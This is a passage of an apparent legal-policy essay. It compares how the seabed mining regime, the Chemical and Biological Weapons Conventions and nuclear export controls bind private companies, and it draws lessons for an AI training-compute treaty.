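Under Article 153, a private company may explore or mine the Area only if a state party sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages the Area on behalf of mankind. The company must have the nationality of a state party or be effectively controlled by a state party or its nationals. If it has the nationality of one state but nationals of another effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. No state has to sponsor anyone. The Authority controls the work under the contract, and the parties must help it secure compliance. Article 139 gives the parties the "responsibility to ensure" that activities in the Area conform to Part XI, whether a government or a company carries them out.

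In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific state, and Tonga each sponsored a company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., that wanted to explore areas reserved for the Authority and developing countries. Nauru then worried about who would pay for an accident. It told the Authority that a state that permits a mine on land generally risks only what it already has, but a state that sponsors a mine at sea could lose more than it has. In response, the Authority's Council in 2010 asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) three general questions about a sponsoring state's responsibility.

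The Chamber's unanimous reply, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), treats the "responsibility to ensure" as a duty of due diligence. A sponsor must make the "best possible efforts" to get its contractor to obey the rules, but it does not guarantee that the contractor will. The standard rises with the risk, so mining demands more of the sponsor than exploration does. Measures that are adequate now may also become inadequate as scientists learn more. A sponsor that disregards plausible indications of danger fails in its duty, even if the evidence of harm is incomplete.

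The sponsor must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force throughout the company's contract with the Authority. It can choose them to suit its own legal system, provided they are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. A private agreement between the sponsor and the company is not enough, because other states might never see it and could not invoke it against the sponsor. By the same standard, a government that had promised to restrain AI developers could not rely solely on a contract with each of them.

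A contractor's misconduct does not count as the sponsoring state's own. The state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure is proven to have caused damage. If a state that has met its duties sponsors a company that badly damages the seabed and then goes bankrupt, the state does not have to pay and the loss goes uncompensated. The ITLOS judges recognised this gap but found no basis for making the state pay what the company could not. They suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

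Nauru had also asked whether developing countries could afford to be sponsors. The Chamber held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general duties, although particular rules may take a state's capabilities into account. It reasoned that otherwise businesses in developed countries could set up companies in developing ones and have them sponsored there in the hope of lighter regulation. It warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience under which shipowners register vessels in lenient countries.

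The warning fits the case that led to the opinion, since The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, later acquired both the Nauruan and the Tongan company. Equal duties remove the legal advantage of choosing a poor state as a sponsor, but they do not give that state more inspectors or the ships to carry them to a mine in mid-ocean. The opinion also concerns only companies choosing among states that have accepted the convention, and The Metals Company has since turned to a state that has not.

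### The American statute

The United States is not a party to the convention. Its *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980) lets the government license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed, "in the exercise of the high seas freedom". The act disclaims American sovereignty over the deep seabed and ownership of its resources, as the 2015 space resource law did for celestial bodies.

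Congress meant the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* to be temporary. The act opens by describing an "interim procedure" pending an international regime, and it also encourages the Secretary of State to negotiate a comprehensive law of the sea treaty. Most other countries later joined that treaty, but the United States kept the interim act. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued rules for exploration licences in 1981 and for commercial recovery permits in 1989.

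In April 2025 President Trump ordered the responsible agencies to speed up seabed mining permits (Executive Order 14285). The Metals Company applied for one the same month. It had moved its efforts to the American system early that year, while negotiations at the Authority over a mining code were stalled, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). As of May 2026, the Authority had issued rules for exploration but none for commercial mining.

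### The Metals Company's application

The applicant is The Metals Company USA, an American subsidiary. It first applied for a commercial recovery permit in April 2025, for about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Early in 2026 it filed a combined application for an exploration licence and a mining permit covering about 65,000 square kilometres, known as USA-A. According to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026), this was the first filing under a new NOAA procedure that reviews the two together.

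NOAA found the application in substantial compliance with the act in March 2026 and in full compliance on 28 April. It published the application in August, held a hearing on 13 October and accepted public comments until 19 October, receiving more than 1,600. In a letter of 3 November, the agency postponed its next decision from the end of October to mid-December, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

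In that decision, NOAA will only determine whether to certify the application, according to the company's update and Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a decision on the licence and permit themselves. Certification would mean that the company has the money and technical ability for the work and that its mining plan meets the statutory requirements. NOAA would then have to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments on it and complete it before deciding on the permit.

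The timetable has already slipped. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reported that in the spring the company expected the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027. By November 2026 its chairman, Gerard Barron, would say only that it could have the permit within about a year.

A separate application, USA-B, is for exploration only and covers about 122,000 square kilometres, which the company estimates hold 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules. NOAA certified the application in May 2026 and announced in August that it would prepare an environmental impact statement. In early December The Metals Company still had neither an American licence nor a permit.

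Other firms are taking the same route. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reported that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had received a finding of substantial compliance for its plans to explore the Pacific seabed. In September, according to Edstrom (2026), in *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*, the government planned to begin issuing permits within months. It may also help to fund the industry. The Metals Company, which wants to build a processing plant in Brownsville, Texas, says that two federal agencies are considering financial support. A party to the convention would plainly breach its obligations if it licensed and subsidised mining without the Authority's approval, but the United States is not a party.

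Opponents have turned to American law. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they accuse the agency of withholding relevant material from the public, in violation of the 1980 act. The suit does not depend on the convention's ban, so even if the groups win, NOAA could publish the material and repeat the procedure.

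### Can a state outside the convention license the mining?

The American argument starts from the freedom of the high seas, which is much older than the convention. Every state may sail and fish in waters that no state owns, and the United States holds that every state may also collect minerals from the seabed below. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS* quotes the finding in the 1980 act that seabed mining is one of these freedoms, subject to reasonable regard for the interests of other states. On this view, a state loses the freedom only by consenting to give it up, and the United States never consented to Part XI. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports the argument, as does a passage in the 2011 opinion where the ITLOS Chamber describes the seabed rules as treaty law that binds only those who have accepted it.

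The main reply is that the ban has become customary law and so binds the United States even though it isn't a party. Article 137 uses the words "No State" without limiting them to parties, and most of the world's states have accepted it. In 1970, before the convention existed, the UN General Assembly declared, with no votes against, that neither states nor persons could appropriate the Area. The Chamber's remark about treaty law doesn't settle whether the ban is customary law, because nobody had asked the Chamber about custom.

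Even a customary rule may not bind a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The 1980 act looks like an objection because it asserts a right to mine without any international body's permission. But the act is also labeled interim and encourages treaty negotiations, so one could also read it as a stopgap until states agreed on a common system.

Whether the ban binds the United States depends largely on which part of Article 137 has become customary law. The United States agrees, including in its own act, that nobody may claim sovereignty over the seabed, but it denies that a miner needs a contract with the Authority. The contract requirement is harder to establish as a duty for every state, because the Authority exists only under a treaty that the United States did not join. No international court has decided the question, and the Chamber has no jurisdiction over the United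 States. The argument from customary law is respectable, but it would be unwise to rely on it to stop a mining ship.

A more practical argument concerns the party states whose companies take part. Canada is a party, and Article 139 covers companies that a party's nationals "effectively control", so on a natural reading Canada must ensure that a Canadian firm's American subsidiary complies with Part XI. Canada could respond that it is not sponsoring the American application, and that the Chamber's 2011 opinion read the article as referring to sponsoring states. But the Chamber assumed that no company could work in the Area without a sponsor. A court might well refuse to extend its reading to a company that has bypassed sponsorship, since the company would then escape supervision by breaking the rule that requires it.

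Other parties to the treaty have similar duties because of the company's partners. Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, is working with The Metals Company on the collection system and the production ship, *Hidden Gem*. Raising nodules to the surface is clearly an activity in the Area. The Metals Company also says it may send its first nodules to the Japanese firm PAMCO's plant in Hachinohe, because the one in Brownsville may not be ready in time. The Chamber held that processing on land is not an activity in the Area, so Japan's duty under Article 139 probably does not cover the plant. But Article 137 forbids anyone to acquire rights in minerals recovered outside the treaty system, and forbids recognition of such rights. Japan would have difficulty reconciling that with letting a Japanese company buy the nodules, and somewhat less difficulty if PAMCO only processed them for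 a fee.

### The response of the Authority and its members

The Authority cannot veto a NOAA permit. In 2025 its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state, whether or not it is a party to the convention, may exploit the Area outside the convention's framework. China also protested the American order. That July the Authority's Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to look into whether companies with exploration contracts were complying with their obligations. This gives the Authority some influence over a firm that wants to keep its contracts while seeking American permits through another subsidiary, but none over a firm that has never dealt with it.

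Some parties had passed laws for their sponsored companies long before the dispute. The 2011 opinion mentions Germany's seabed mining law and similar Czech legislation. Such laws help the Authority control companies that apply to it. But to stop mining under an American permit, parties would have to restrain their own investors and contractors or deny the minerals a market. A mining code could also draw some companies back by offering them a lawful way to mine, but the Authority's members must first agree on one.

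In the test case, suppose the AI treaty forbids any "State or person" to train above the compute threshold, and the developer moves the training run to a subsidiary in a non-party state. The host state could license the run under its own law. Some draft AI treaties contain clauses aimed at non-parties, but the home state can still regulate the parent company. The treaty should therefore make each party responsible for foreign subsidiaries that its companies control, and this duty should not depend on sponsorship or a licence. The treaty could also forbid the parties' companies to supply chips or staff for the run, and forbid anyone in the parties' territory to buy or use the resulting model. A ban on the model would be harder to enforce than one on nodules, which have to reach a smelter by ship, because the subsidiary could send the model's files over a network. The parties would also have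 less time to act than in the seabed case, where The Metals Company was still waiting for a permit about nineteen months after it first applied.

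## Chemical weapons: a treaty that makes states criminalise and inspect private activity

Unlike the seabed convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not name private persons in its ban. In Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. Article VII extends the ban to private persons, including chemical firms, by requiring each party to make it a crime for them to do what the party itself has promised not to do. Article VI requires each party to keep account of the plants whose products could serve as weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks these accounts, and its inspectors visit industrial plants about four times a week.

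The convention had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified, so a company that wanted to be based outside the treaty would have few countries to choose from.

### The state's promise as a crime for everyone else

Article I already covers much delegation. Each state party undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids states to do. A government that paid a contractor to make nerve agent would breach the treaty by paying, even if it did not control the contractor.

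A state does not assist private activity merely by ignoring it, so Article VII goes further. Each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons", including companies, from any activity that the convention prohibits to a state party, and must enact penal legislation to that effect. These duties apply throughout its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction. The party must also not permit such activity in any place under its control, which would include land its army occupies. Finally, it must extend its penal law to its own nationals wherever they act.

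This last duty applies only to natural persons. A chemist who makes nerve agent abroad must face prosecution in her home country, but the convention does not require the same for a company that makes it at a foreign plant. Decisions at the company's headquarters might still count as assistance on home territory, and a state may legislate for its companies abroad. The omission does little harm because nearly every possible host is also a party and must criminalise the same conduct on its own territory. The omission would matter much more in an AI treaty with a few dozen members.

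Article VII requires states to prohibit private parties from doing whatever the convention prohibits to a state, without listing private offences separately. National law must therefore ban helping anyone with a prohibited activity, as well as production itself, so a supplier who knowingly sells the ingredients for a weapon should also be committing a crime.

States have implemented this through their own statutes. Britain passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, and ministers report to Parliament on it every year, most recently in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The US Supreme Court read the American implementing act narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Botswana's statute, published in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, provides for declarations, inspections, powers of entry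 and jurisdiction abroad. It also rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences, so a contractor could not escape punishment by proving that a minister had ordered the work.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

The convention could not ban all toxic chemicals, because industry depends on many of them. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but can also be used as a weapon. Article II therefore counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

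The criterion combines intent with quantity, which an outsider can measure. Nobody can inspect intent directly, but a firm that holds fifty tonnes of a precursor and has customers for only two will have trouble showing that the rest has a legitimate purpose.

It also spares the drafters from having to foresee every poison. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists began synthesising it in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a fatal one. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The definition therefore covers epibatidine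 used as a poison without covering the same molecule made for painkiller research.

A chemical's permitted purpose is harder to verify than to define. Police may lawfully use tear gas, but Article I forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. States must declare the riot control agents they hold, but they need not accept regular inspections of them. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the organisation therefore cannot verify that police use is the only use. Its laboratories have confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected along the front. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using such agents there and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).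 The evidence came from the battlefield, and inspectors could not have found it earlier by examining canisters in a depot.

### From a factory's records to an international inspection

Article VI of the convention requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors serve only permitted purposes, on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments write such laws, concludes that states must regulate and oversee these activities. To make this manageable, the convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority (NACWC), lists the grounds for selection as toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful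 use, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

The amounts below are yearly totals, and the last column gives the OPCW's count of its industry inspections.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Every approved facility, except laboratories making under 100 grams for research or medicine | Every declared facility | 11 |
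| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 130 |

A few Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower limits, down to one kilogram for a declaration. For unscheduled compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the declaration limit falls to 30 tonnes.

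A private plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, a chemical used in inks and dyes that is also an immediate precursor of mustard gas, is well over the one-tonne threshold for reporting. National law must therefore require the plant to report to the government's National Authority. The government then reports to the OPCW in The Hague. It must declare what the plant expects to make at least 60 days before each year begins, and what the plant actually made within 90 days after the year ends. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the wording that places this duty on the state: "[e]ach State Party shall make annual declarations". A government with no law requiring the plant to report would therefore be in breach itself if the plant went undeclared.

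At 12 tonnes, the plant's output is also above the threshold for inspection. The OPCW must notify the government at least 48 hours before its team reaches the site, and the team may stay for up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree. Inspectors check that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are correct and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. Much of this work involves comparing records of raw materials with output, and output with sales and stock, and any discrepancy needs an explanation. A site can receive at most two such inspections a year.

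If the explanation is poor, the OPCW still cannot fine the company or close the plant. It raises the matter with the government, whose prosecutors can do both under the statute that Article VII required the state to pass.

The convention also affects a plant's foreign sales, because since 2000 it has barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it, except in weak mixtures. This gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join, and American producers made that argument when the Senate debated ratification in 1997. The seabed convention has no comparable restriction on those who buy from or supply a miner licensed by a non-party, although its refusal to recognise the miner's title may also deter buyers.

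In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, and it planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It warned in March that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so international inspectors don't visit most of them in a given year, and national authorities have to do most of the monitoring.

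Routine inspections also cover only sites that a state has declared. For undeclared sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, which any party can request against another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse, though three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection they think unfounded. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Ordinary procedures can miss a great deal, as they did in Syria. It joined in 2013 and the OPCW soon had doubts about its declaration, but inspectors could not begin to visit the suspected sites freely until after the Assad government fell in December 2024. More than 100 sites may have been involved. Syria was concealing its own programme, but a government could also make a false declaration to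 conceal a company's.

### How many states have passed the laws

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that on 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force, 130 of its 193 parties had legislation covering everything the OPCW calls the initial measures. Another 36 had some of the measures in law. The remaining 27 had passed no legislation or had not told the OPCW of any.

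The initial measures are a minimum for states without weapons or declarable plants. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, the extension of criminal law to acts abroad, and controls on toxic chemicals and on trade in scheduled chemicals. A state with a chemical industry needs further rules, such as those on declarations and inspections, and 126 parties had adopted at least one of these. Some parties with declarable plants had not yet reported any such rules.

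The count relies on governments' own reports. When a state did not answer the yearly questionnaire, the OPCW generally carried over its earlier status, and only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied. The count also does not measure enforcement. The result is still fairly good by the standards of international law, and 192 parties had at least designated a National Authority. But a third of the parties had not fully met Article VII's requirements, even though almost no government openly defends the forbidden activity. Under an AI treaty, parliaments would have to outlaw something that their own companies want to do and that many voters use.

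### Aum Shinrikyo and the law before and after 1995

Before the convention was in force, Japan saw the harm that can follow when no statute bans private production of chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group led by Shoko Asahara, recruited trained chemists, bought chemicals and equipment through companies it had founded, and built a plant near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked as planned, but the group's chemists made tens of kilograms of sarin in smaller batches. They also made a little VX, which members used to murder a man in Osaka in December 1994.

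On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of judges hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died, the last of them in 2008, and hundreds fell ill. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. Thirteen or fourteen people died, depending on how one counts later deaths, and more than 5,000 sought treatment.

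Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but had not ratified it, and no Japanese law specifically made it a crime to manufacture or possess sarin. The police could use the offences of murder and preparing for murder only if they could connect a chemical with a plan to kill somebody. They had clues from Aum's compound, where neighbours complained of fumes in July 1994 and soil collected that autumn contained traces left by sarin production. After a newspaper reported the traces on New Year's Day 1995, Aum destroyed most of its stock. The police were preparing a large raid for 22 March, but Aum attacked the subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the raid.

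The gap in the law was only one of the investigation's problems. Investigators had at first suspected a Matsumoto resident whose own wife was among the victims, and they were wary of moving against a registered religious body. A ban on making sarin would have let them treat the soil samples alone as evidence of a crime, but it would not have prevented either mistake.

Within five weeks of the subway attack, Japan's parliament passed two laws. One banned chemical weapons and regulated their ingredients, as ratification of the convention required. The other set prison terms of up to seven years for making or possessing sarin and similar substances, and up to life for releasing them. Japan ratified the convention in September. Because the new offences could not apply to earlier acts, prosecutors charged members who had built the plant with preparing for murder.

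If the convention had been in force, its inspections probably would not have stopped Aum, because no one would have declared the plant. National law would have had a better chance, by making production a crime and controlling the sale of ingredients, which Aum's companies had been buying with little difficulty. Of the two articles, the one on declarations and inspections suits a company that works openly and has a licence to lose, while the one on criminal law is for people who never intended to report anything. A frontier developer, with its known offices, investors and electricity contracts, is much more like the thiodiglycol plant than like Aum.

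Aum also tried to make biological weapons, although Japan had already made producing them a crime in 1982, the year it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The group sprayed preparations of botulinum and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s. The attempts failed because the material was harmless or badly made, and the authorities learned of them only after the subway attack.

### The Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors

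The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar clause in Article IV. It obliges each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The convention also defines the weapons by purpose, as agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Unlike Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IV does not expressly require penal legislation or mention nationals abroad. Security Council Resolution 1540 later called for every state to adopt laws against private weapons programmes.

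The larger difference is that nobody inspects for compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties exchange yearly reports about their laboratories and vaccine plants, and they settle suspicions by consultation. Wasil and colleagues describe the best-known result, a secret Soviet programme called Biopreparat that ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and made anthrax and smallpox weapons. The Soviet Union was a party to the treaty and one of its three depositaries. The outside world learned the extent of the programme from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992.

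Biopreparat was a state programme, so it breached the promise in Article I, and even a perfect law against private laboratories would not have affected it. It is indirectly relevant to companies, because if a programme of that size could escape notice for well over a decade, other parties have little hope of judging whether a government is preventing misuse in a biotechnology firm with forty employees.

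Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two American reasons: inspections might expose commercial secrets, and they would still miss work at undeclared sites. Both objections would arise again over inspections of AI laboratories. The question remains open for the convention. A working group of its parties met in Geneva in August 2026 with compliance, verification and national implementation on its agenda, according to CBW Events, a project that records developments in the field. CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* lists a report whose title mentions disagreements over verification and financing.

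### Chemical plants and training runs

Writers on AI governance often cite the chemical convention as a model. Wasil and colleagues compare it with four other security arrangements and conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, for which they suggest on-site and challenge inspections, access to code and data centres, and chips that alert an international authority to unauthorised work. However, all the violators in their case studies are governments, and the paper mentions national legislation only briefly. For a treaty that has to restrain companies, the penal law and the National Authority may deserve more attention than the disputes over Syria.

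*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the convention as one of the inspirations for its proposed "Compute Pause Button". The plan would track chips from factory to data centre, restrict who may buy them, and stop training runs above a compute threshold. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure regulators have used to trigger closer scrutiny. It favours a threshold over tests of a model's dangerous abilities because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

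The ten-tonne limit for thiodiglycol only determines whether inspectors come, and a plant may lawfully make 500 tonnes. In this plan, by contrast, a training run above the compute threshold for the pause would itself be forbidden, just as producing sarin is forbidden outside a few approved facilities. An AI treaty could use both kinds of threshold, with a lower one for declarations and a higher one for the ban.

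The threshold would also become outdated sooner than the schedules. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the figure, using tests of what smaller runs can achieve. The chemical convention had a mild version of this problem. Its schedules did not list the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the amendment adding them took effect only in 2020. The attack was still illegal because the general purpose criterion covers chemicals that are not on any schedule.

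A similar backstop for AI could make a training run unlawful even if it fell just under the threshold, but it would have to refer to the abilities that a developer expects or discovers in a model, and would need a duty to stop and report when they appear. Purpose is a poor guide to a training run because a developer usually intends a general model to do whatever customers will pay for, and that intention can be honest even if the model turns out to be able to break into computer networks. Quantity is also a less useful test than it is for chemicals. A small-town ink maker does not need fifty tonnes of a mustard precursor, whereas more computation improves a model for nearly every lawful use. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may also look much like one running a model for customers.

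The other weak point is that trained models can be copied. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare what went in with what came out, and a diverted tonne of thiodiglycol would leave a shortfall. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in files that can be copied without changing the originals. The OPCW could watch a chemical stockpile burn and certify that it was gone, but no one could certify in the same way that a deleted model had no copies elsewhere. Verification for AI therefore depends far more on inspection before the weights exist. At that stage, AI inspectors would have some advantages over chemical inspectors. Frontier training takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can afford it, while phosphorus trichloride is an ordinary industrial product.

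If the AI treaty in the test case copied the chemical convention, the home state would promise never to train above the threshold or help anyone else do so. The grant and the cheap electricity would then breach the treaty by themselves. The state would also have to make training the model a crime, even if the company planned only to use it internally. The company would report its large computing clusters, and international inspectors could arrive two days after giving notice. The treaty should also require notice before each large run, because a three-month run could begin and end between yearly declarations. As in the seabed case, it should cover foreign subsidiaries controlled by its parties' companies. Otherwise an engineer who trained the model in a non-party state would face prosecution on her return, while her employer could argue that its foreign subsidiary had done the training.

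## Nuclear supply networks: private traders and gaps in national law

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, does not require its parties to make private weapons work a crime. Until 2003, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan and a circle of traders exploited this gap to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya with equipment for enriching uranium. Much of it passed through countries that had joined the treaty but had no law against the trade. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every state to pass such laws.

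### What Articles I to III leave to national law

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), distinguishes nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, from all other parties. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars the other parties from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from seeking or receiving any help in making them. A non-nuclear-weapon state therefore breaches Article II if it buys bomb-making help, whether from a private trader or another government.

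The treaty is much looser about sellers. Article I's ban on assistance binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so Malaysia, for example, never expressly promised not to help Libya build a bomb. Article III.2 forbids every party to "provide" a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, for peaceful purposes unless international safeguards cover the material. But it treats the state as the supplier and does not mention private traders. A government that licenses an export has arguably provided the goods, but a government with no licensing law may never learn of the sale.

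Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out under Article III.1. They apply to all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon party's peaceful activities, including material in private plants. A workshop that cuts aluminium has no uranium for the IAEA to account for.

The treaty left the rest to national export controls. Supplier countries, mainly those in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each member enforces the lists through its own law. Khan's traders worked in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which belonged to the group.

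### Khan's customers and suppliers

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm that helped develop gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he came to run the state laboratory that enriched the country's uranium. He equipped the laboratory through European engineers and middlemen, and later used some of the same people to sell centrifuge technology abroad.

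Much of the public information about the sales comes from the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which relies heavily on statements by B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir said that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian paid about three million dollars for them in cash, carried in two briefcases.

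Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant. Tahir said Libya approached the network in 1997, when he and Khan met Libyan representatives in Istanbul. Libya later told the IAEA that its first contact with the network came about a decade earlier than it had previously admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The traders divided the order among several countries. A workshop in Libya, using machines from Spain and Italy, was to make the parts that Libya could not buy. In September 2004, police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found 11 freight containers holding a two-storey steel system for feeding gas through 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

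### A shipment of centrifuge parts

The best-documented part of the order began when Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian workshop, bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from Bikar Metal, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The Malaysian police said these grades of aluminium were not controlled items. Germany had stricter export rules than most countries, but they could not stop a sale of unlisted metal.

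SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Tahir placed an order with the company worth about 13 million ringgit (3.4 million dollars at the time) and sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to supervise the work. Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished and erased the files from the company's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's atomic energy act did not control such parts, and the country had not signed the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement under which states report exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

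The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, and that even trained experts could not positively identify the parts as belonging to centrifuges. They also pointed out that the seized goods included no rotors, without which a centrifuge cannot work. But American and European officials told the Taipei Times (2004) that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enrichment. The police's own inventory partly supports the officials, because it lists 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which looks like an order for complete sets. Article III.2 covered the parts if they were "especially designed", although Malaysia could still argue that a private workshop had provided them.

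Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The paperwork showed no destination beyond Dubai. Tahir then arranged for the goods to go on to Libya. A law on re-export would have mattered most at this step, but the Emirates did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2007. Malaysia had no legal means to make the Dubai company prove who would use the parts.

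American and British intelligence services were following the shipment. At the German government's request, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Taranto, in Italy, where it docked on 4 October 2003 and officials removed five containers. To stop the ship on the high seas, a foreign navy would have needed permission from the state whose flag it flew. Tahir said that Turkish-supplied goods on the same ship still reached Libya, as did electrical equipment he sent through Dubai two weeks later. If he was right, enforcement was patchy even after the governments knew about the network.

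Libya, the buyer, was the only participant that had clearly broken the NPT. It had been a party since 1975, and in March 2004 the IAEA's board found that its secret activities did not comply with its safeguards agreement, the Arms Control Association reported. Inspections had not uncovered the programme. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

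### How far Pakistan was involved

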